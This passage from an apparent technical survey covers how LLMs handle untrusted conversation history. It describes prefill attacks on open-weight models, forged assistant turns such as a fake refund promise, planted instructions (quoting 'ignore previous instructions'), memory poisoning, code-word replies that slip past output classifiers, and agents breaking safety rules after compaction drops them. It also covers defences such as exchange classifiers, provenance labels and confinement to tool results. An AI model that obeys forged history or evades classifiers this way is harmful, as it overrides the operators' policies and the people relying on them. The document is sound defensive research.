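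Later work has extended the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly the training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe replies. In all three models tested, total suppression was about three times as large as with a standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually worn off, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models trained in stages also resisted prefill better.

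*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of models that continue a reply after a harmful start. The study inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant turn into the middle of a reply and examined the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless replies were much easier to tell apart from the state at these tokens than from the state at the last ordinary word, and the difference between them became clearer as the reply got longer. The model's internal state apparently still reflects the harm deep into a reply, but the model doesn't act on it. Since every new reply begins with the same kind of tokens, the state there may also reflect harm in a fabricated earlier turn, though this experiment didn't test that.

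Recovery matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't stop people from prefilling answers when they run a model on their own computers. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 50 open-weight models from six providers in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) and found all of them vulnerable. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. For some of the reported success rates, a request counted as answered if any of more than a hundred attempts worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Training can't fully protect a model whose weights are public. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to retraining on harmful examples.

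### Judging a request afresh

A model can avoid much of the problem by checking each request against the current rules, whatever its earlier turns appear to have agreed to. Suppose a shop's system prompt allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and offers repair or store credit after that. On 2 May, a customer asks for a refund on a £40 kettle that arrived on 12 March, 51 days earlier. The conversation history contains an assistant turn promising a full refund.

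| In the history | What the model should keep | What it should not assume |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reports the delivery date and a broken heating element | Facts to check against the order record | That the kettle qualifies for a refund |
| The customer wants the money to buy another kettle | The customer's aim, which store credit might also meet | That the aim changes the policy |
| The assistant promises a refund | The fact that the customer has seen a promise and may be relying on it | That the shop has approved the refund |

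The model should then treat the request as it would if the same customer, with the same kettle, had asked for a refund in a new chat. The policy doesn't allow a refund, so the model shouldn't issue one. It should tell the customer that the earlier message was wrong, offer the repair or store credit, and pass the complaint to someone who can make an exception. The shop may well honour the promise, but its staff should decide that.

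This works without any forgery detection, which is a big advantage because models are poor at recognising altered earlier turns. The promise doesn't give the model permission to pay, whether the model made it by mistake or someone inserted a promise the shop never made.

A developer can test for this by running the conversation many times with the promise and many times without it. The refund rate should be the same:

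P(refund | policy, facts, promise) = P(refund | policy, facts)

If the model never pays without the promise but pays in 6 runs out of 20 with it, the model is treating the promise as permission. It should ignore the promise when deciding whether to pay, but still address it in the reply, because a customer who has read the promise deserves an explanation. For conflicts, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. That would go too far here, because the reply would leave out the explanation.

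Promises within the rules are harder to handle. Suppose the shop lets the assistant offer up to £10 in goodwill credit, and an earlier turn contains a £5 offer. A sensible policy would be to keep that promise, because the assistant was allowed to make it. Earlier turns could then determine which permitted option the assistant chooses, but not add new ones. Someone could gain a little by fabricating an offer, but no more than the £10 the shop already allows.

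### Does the model learn the ranking or the attacks?

A model trained on thousands of planted commands may learn to spot phrases like "ignore previous instructions" without learning anything about which sources to trust. It would then resist familiar attacks but fail on a politely worded one. In *IH-Benchmark*, system-message and tool-output results are only weakly related, which suggests that models don't learn a single ranking of sources and apply it everywhere. Role probes also suggest this, since models identify a speaker more by style than by label.

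*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on the other side. Its training examples are conflicts nobody would normally write. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response is to add the tags without swapping the case. Neither instruction looks like an attack, so the model can't just learn to spot suspicious phrases.

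Training on these puzzles made two models better at following the ranking on four benchmarks of more realistic tasks, which included conflicts that hadn't appeared in training. Adding the puzzles to part of an existing training set also worked better than using that part alone. The models must have learned something more general than a list of attacks. But the puzzles only include conflicts between system messages and user messages, so the results don't show whether a model would learn to give earlier assistant turns the right weight.

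Benchmarks can test whether a model follows the ranking or just prefers certain instructions by running each conflict in both directions. Control Illusion, another benchmark described in *Position, Role or Label?*, does this with 100 tasks and six pairs of conflicting instructions, for 1,200 prompts. Suppose a model answers in English 90% of the time regardless of its instructions. When the system message asks for English and the user asks for French, it would score 90% and appear to obey the system message. When the requests are swapped, it would score only 10%.

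A model that has learned the ranking perfectly still depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that training a model to favour privileged roles gives more influence to any text wrongly labelled as privileged. If the model gives system messages more weight, an attacker gains more by passing a web page off as one.

### The cost of too much distrust

A model that ignored its history would resist every fabricated turn, but it would be a poor assistant. OpenAI's rules also count excessive suspicion as an error. In one example, a shop assistant may not offer free shipping, and the developer includes a customer's quoted preferences with an instruction to follow them on style only. The preferences are for a thank-you at the end of every reply and any shipping discount the customer wants. OpenAI marks a reply as wrong if it gives free shipping, and also if it refuses free shipping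 but leaves out the thank-you.

Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing, a simplification they hoped to refine. That would be a poor rule for a modern coding agent, which often needs to follow instructions in a project's files. OpenAI now tells its models to give instructions in such files some of the user's authority when they fit the task, and to check with the user when following them could cause serious side effects.

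Developers who write sample replies into a conversation are fabricating turns, but they want the model to copy the tone and length of those replies. The model can do so without treating them as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that training can preserve this ability, since their model ignored demonstrations of misconduct but still learned a harmless labelling rule from examples.

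Edited drafts need similar treatment. If a user rewrites the second paragraph of the model's cover letter and asks for a third, the model should continue from the user's version. Restoring its own wording would not help the user, even if the model correctly noticed that the user had changed the paragraph. The model should become cautious only if the edit adds something that matters beyond style, such as a qualification the user never mentioned having.

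Role-play is the hardest of these cases because the history is supposed to contain things the assistant wouldn't say as itself. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, don't count this as dishonesty, because both sides know the model is playing a part. They list refusing to engage with clear fiction as a fault of overcautious models, and warn that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. A model can play a villain for fifty turns, keeping the voice and plot consistent. If the user then asks for working instructions for the villain's poison, the model should decide whether to give them as it would if someone had pasted the story into a new chat and asked the same thing.

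## What should be filtered out of the history, and what does filtering cost?

A model can only judge the text that a service gives it. The service can block a conversation by refusing to answer or by passing the request to a less capable model. It can remove turns or replace them with a summary. It can also confine untrusted text to a channel, such as tool results, where the model is supposed to treat it as data.

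Blocking can stop a dangerous reply no matter who wrote the earlier turns, but it doesn't help with a false promise of a refund, because nothing in that conversation looks dangerous. Removing an assistant turn deletes a fabricated agreement, but also anything useful in that turn. A summary may keep the agreement but omit who wrote it. Confinement keeps the text available and gives it less authority, but the model still processes it and may treat its claims as true or follow its instructions.

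### How much history a chat needs

Huang and colleagues, who found that sending only the newest message lowers answer quality, also tested three milder cuts to the history. They used 350 conversations of five to ten rounds, 200 from the WildChat collection and 150 from ShareLM. The four models were Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-20B and a distilled version of Llama with 8 billion parameters.

For each reply after the first round, GPT-5 compared a version written with the full history to one written with a reduced history, in random order. It picked the better version or declared a tie on both quality and staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic. The table shows, for each cut, how many of the four models did about as well as they did with the full history.

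| What the model received with the newest message | Staying on topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 4 | 3 |
| Only the previous exchange | 4 | 3 |
| Earlier user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The standard for "about as well" was lenient, allowing a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the two confidence intervals. Even so, the top two settings did well given that they used roughly an eighth of the context, partly because more than a third of the later user messages were self-contained. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier answer, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can sometimes act on without seeing that answer. The other 33.1% referred back without such detail.

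Summaries also made replies about 25% shorter. In one chat about training neural networks, GPT-5 judged the summary-based reply better because it addressed the user's new question. The full-history reply was three times as long and mostly answered the previous question again.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, invented facts and habits of style that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. When the history included its earlier reply, the model copied a setting meant for UMAP into the t-SNE code, causing a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

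The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for such cases, and it found them in 14.3% of the replies and 39.3% of the conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something else. For 96 of the polluted replies, the researchers replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku found no pollution in the new replies.

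This is good evidence that length alone isn't the cause, but the perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, because unrelated text contains no UMAP setting to copy. The researchers also didn't report rerunning the cases with the original history, and some of the errors would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" as if it had written it, which fits the evidence that models often treat altered turns as their own.

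Huang and colleagues also built a filter that decides at each turn whether to keep the assistant's replies. It keeps them when

P(full history gives the better answer) − λ × (length of the replies ÷ average length) ≥ τ

where λ sets how much weight to give the cost of extra text and τ is the cut-off. At one setting, the filter retained over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, with 87% of the tokens.

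The study measured quality, not security. The filter's formula has no term for who wrote a reply, so it would keep a fabricated turn that seemed useful. Dropping all assistant turns should remove false agreements and demonstrations, but it would also remove refusals, which may help a model keep refusing. A one-sentence summary of the history could preserve only the agreement ("The assistant agreed to help"). To test whether omission improves security, a researcher would have to put the same final request after a fabricated agreement, vary how much of the history the model receives, and count compliance with both harmful and harmless requests.

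### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A service that checks messages one at a time can miss a harmful aim spread over several turns, because each message may be harmless by itself. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two lightweight classifiers on 500 artificial conversations that escalated over five turns and ended with an openly malicious request. One classifier mostly reacted to the last message, and would have missed 71% of the conversations if they had stopped a turn earlier. The other flagged every conversation, typically by the second turn. But all 500 followed the same template, whose wording was easy to detect, so a person escalating in their own words would be harder to catch.

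Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the input and the output separately. Anthropic trained them on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what to allow, mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

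Checking the input and output with separate classifiers left a gap. If a model replies in code words set up earlier in the conversation, the reply looks harmless to a classifier that reads only the output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed this gap with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the reply together with the conversation before it. It needed 50% more computing power than the two separate classifiers, so the researchers then looked for ways to reduce the computation.

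They used a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage. A false alarm at the first stage costs only some extra computing, so that stage can be quick to suspect. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first passes on a share f, the average cost is

c = c₁ + f × c₂

In the first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂, and f was about 10%. Setting c₂ to 1 gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the internal state that the protected model computes anyway, so c₁ is close to zero. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, which makes the total about 0.055, an eighth of the first cascade's.

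A probe gives a score at every token, so one odd word could set off an alarm. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's, weighting them nearly equally. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

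The next table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
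| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, we would expect 198,000 queries to reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and if the queries were independent, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

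Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the separate classifiers in the table, which are the fairer comparison.

A classifier like this checks whether the reply is dangerous in context. It can do this without establishing whether earlier turns are genuine, which makes it a useful backup defense against forged histories. But it covers only the subjects in its rules, and the red-teaming didn't separately measure slow escalation over many turns.

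### What false alarms cost

Average refusal rates can hide who gets refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related queries on top of those the model itself refused. A chemistry student would therefore have noticed the classifiers far more than someone asking for recipes.

Anthropic accepted much greater losses from filtering when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. It sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that the safeguards lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. This cut biology-related switches to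 the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), though professional work in areas such as virology still triggered them. False alarms can also cost developers money, since Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifiers stop before Claude writes anything.

Other conversation-level classifiers perform very differently from one another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares three on conversations written by people, using AUROC (0.5 is chance). Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, and CRA-Net, which was trained only on artificial conversations, scored 0.919. Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695, despite scoring close to 1 on artificial conversations, so a developer should test a classifier on conversations written by people before relying on it.

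A classifier can also attach a warning to a message instead of blocking it. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested this in medical conversations, using a classifier based on GPT-4.1-mini to label each message with a type of risk. By the fourth turn the classifier chose the right label only 48.5% of the time, but its labels still cut unsafe replies from 78.8% to 26.6%, so even a warning of the wrong type was evidently better than none. The same classifier raised false alarms on 45% of 100 harmless test prompts, while one based on Claude Sonnet did so on 16%. Some of these false alarms would matter less as warnings than as blocks, because the model could still answer.

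### Summaries that lose the rules

Agents often work for so long that their history no longer fits within the model's context limit. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies compaction, in which software replaces the history with a shorter version once it reaches a set share of that limit, such as 80%. The paper tests whether the shorter version keeps side constraints, such as an instruction not to contact a client.

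*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compaction kept an average of only 17% of user constraints on this test, and that agents usually did worse than with no compaction. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them, so that they stay in the context word for word, preserved most of them.

The good results for summaries in ordinary chats may not conflict with this, because Huang and colleagues kept every user message in full and summarised only the assistant's replies, whereas compaction usually rewrites the user's instructions too. On a coding benchmark, replacing old tool outputs with placeholders worked as well as summarising and cost less. Rewriting therefore seems to do more damage than shortening, at least when it alters instructions.

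In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents broke a safety rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 cases where the summary left it out. Harder tasks might make both omissions and violations more likely, so the researchers also edited a summary directly. The model GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when they put it back. Violations also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM looked robust when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's.

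### Summaries that turn claims into facts

A summary can also give text more authority than its source had. Suppose a customer writes, "Your manager approved my refund," and the summary reads "Refund approved by manager." Nobody has checked the claim, but the next model has no sign that it came from the customer, and signing the summary would not fix this.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this authority collapse and found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording a memory's source, date, author and supporting evidence, and how the system transformed it. *Eywa* (2026) goes further by storing the original messages permanently and using extracted facts as an index to them. If the stored fact "Refund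 approved" looks doubtful, the service can look up the customer's sentence it came from.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, turns labels into a rule about what a memory may authorise. The system assigns the label when it stores the text, based on the channel the text arrived through. A note made from several sources gets the lowest label among them:

trust(note) = min(trust of each source)

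If an agent combines the shop's records with a stranger's web page, the resulting note is only as trusted as the web page, however official it sounds. The agent can't use an untrusted memory to authorise a payment or a change of settings unless two independent trusted sources confirm the memory or the user approves that exact action.

In tests on eight models, rewritten or repeated untrusted content led to unauthorised actions 68% of the time when the defence scored the content, and 47% when it tracked each memory's derivation. With the origin rule the rate was zero, and every properly confirmed action still went through. Without confirmation, the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%. When Louck tried tuning a content judge, the only setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

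These results depend on correct labels, so a compromised tool that the system trusts could still do damage. The rule also covers only actions, so a false memory can still distort an ordinary answer. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured this problem.

Karunanidhi added plain false statements to an agent's memory, amounting to 1.2% of the stored text, and accuracy on a memory benchmark fell from 85% to 30%. A screening system that caught 83% of planted instructions in other tests unsurprisingly rejected none of the 360 false statements, because a false sentence about how many playlists somebody has looks just like a true one.

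Ranking memories partly by source helped only in some conditions. The system's default setting made no detectable difference. A stronger setting gave trusted memories a lead of 0.245 points. A perfect match to the question was worth only 0.45, so an untrusted memory had to match the question far better to rank above a trusted one. The stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most untrusted memories were harmless but unneeded, but accuracy fell to 4% when the answers came from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for each kind of source instead, but hasn't built this.

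Memory defences also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four of them on five harmless conversations. A filter that checked memories as the agent retrieved them dropped only 2.2% of them, but each question used ten memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind check found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled drops. Accuracy didn't measurably fall, though the study could have missed a loss of a few points. Running all four defences together used 4.5% more tokens. The provenance check showed no downside, but the data attributed every turn to the user, so the test didn't exercise it.

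### Keeping untrusted text in its own channel

Developers can keep a document in the history without trusting it by confining it to tool results. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends putting third-party text, and any file that the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust, only there, because Claude is trained to be more sceptical of instructions in tool results. Developers should also state what the text is and where it came from, and encode it as JSON, a data format that marks exactly where each piece of text begins and ends. They should keep their own instructions out of tool results, since Claude may ignore them there.

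Encoding a stranger's text as JSON stops it from closing its own container, so software can always find where the text ends. The model may still ignore that boundary, since models identify a speaker more by style than by label. Anthropic therefore also recommends screening tool outputs with a small model and limiting what the agent can do. Blocking the agent's access to the payment system, for example, loses little if the screening works and still protects that system if the screening fails.

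Removing only some of the untrusted content from a history can give developers false confidence. The guide for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, shows how to remove a tool call from the end of an untrusted history so that the developer's program doesn't run it automatically. It also warns that planted text and forged tool results elsewhere in the history still reach the model.

Copies of planted text can also remain after the original is deleted. Anthropic advises deleting later thinking blocks along with the planted text. That advice should extend to summaries and memories written after that point, since they may repeat the text without its source.

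### A worked example

In the refund example, an earlier turn promises a refund for a kettle that the shop's 30-day policy no longer covers. Dropping a piece of text is worthwhile only if

p × (cost of keeping it if it is false) > (1 − p) × (cost of losing it if it is genuine)

where p is the chance that it is false. Suppose 1% of such promises are fabricated, a wrongly paid refund costs £40, and losing a genuine promise costs £1 in staff time (all invented figures). Keeping the promises costs an average of £0.40 per conversation and dropping them costs £0.99. If the assistant keeps the promise as a record of what the customer has read, with no power to authorise payment, the shop avoids most of both costs.

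| Context | Provenance | What to do | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | The shop, through the system prompt | Keep word for word | If a summary drops the 30-day limit, the assistant may pay refunds the shop doesn't allow |
| Customer's account of the fault | The customer, in the service's own record | Keep | If it is lost, the customer has to explain everything again |
| "Your manager approved this" | The customer | Quote as a claim and check it | Believing it could cost £40, and ignoring it could deny an approved refund |
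| Delivery date | The shop's order database | Keep with its source, and look it up again before paying | A wrong date could reverse the decision |
| Assistant's earlier replies | The model, in the service's own record | Summarise, but keep any promise word for word | Without the promise, the assistant can't explain the mistake |
| Assistant turns sent by the customer's browser | Unknown | Drop if the service has its own record, otherwise quote as data | A forged promise could trigger a payment, and dropping a real one would confuse the customer |
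| Pasted email about the kettle | The customer, with an unverified author | Quote as data | The assistant might obey an instruction in it, or miss useful evidence if it is dropped |
| Repair advice from a website | A stranger, through a web tool | Quote as data in the tool result, then drop it when the repair question is settled | Bad advice could damage the kettle or hurt someone |
| Note that the customer prefers store credit | A model's summary of an earlier chat | Keep with a link to the customer's words | An outdated note could lead to the wrong offer |
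| Sample replies that set the tone | The shop | Keep, labelled as examples | The assistant might mistake a refund in a sample for a real one |
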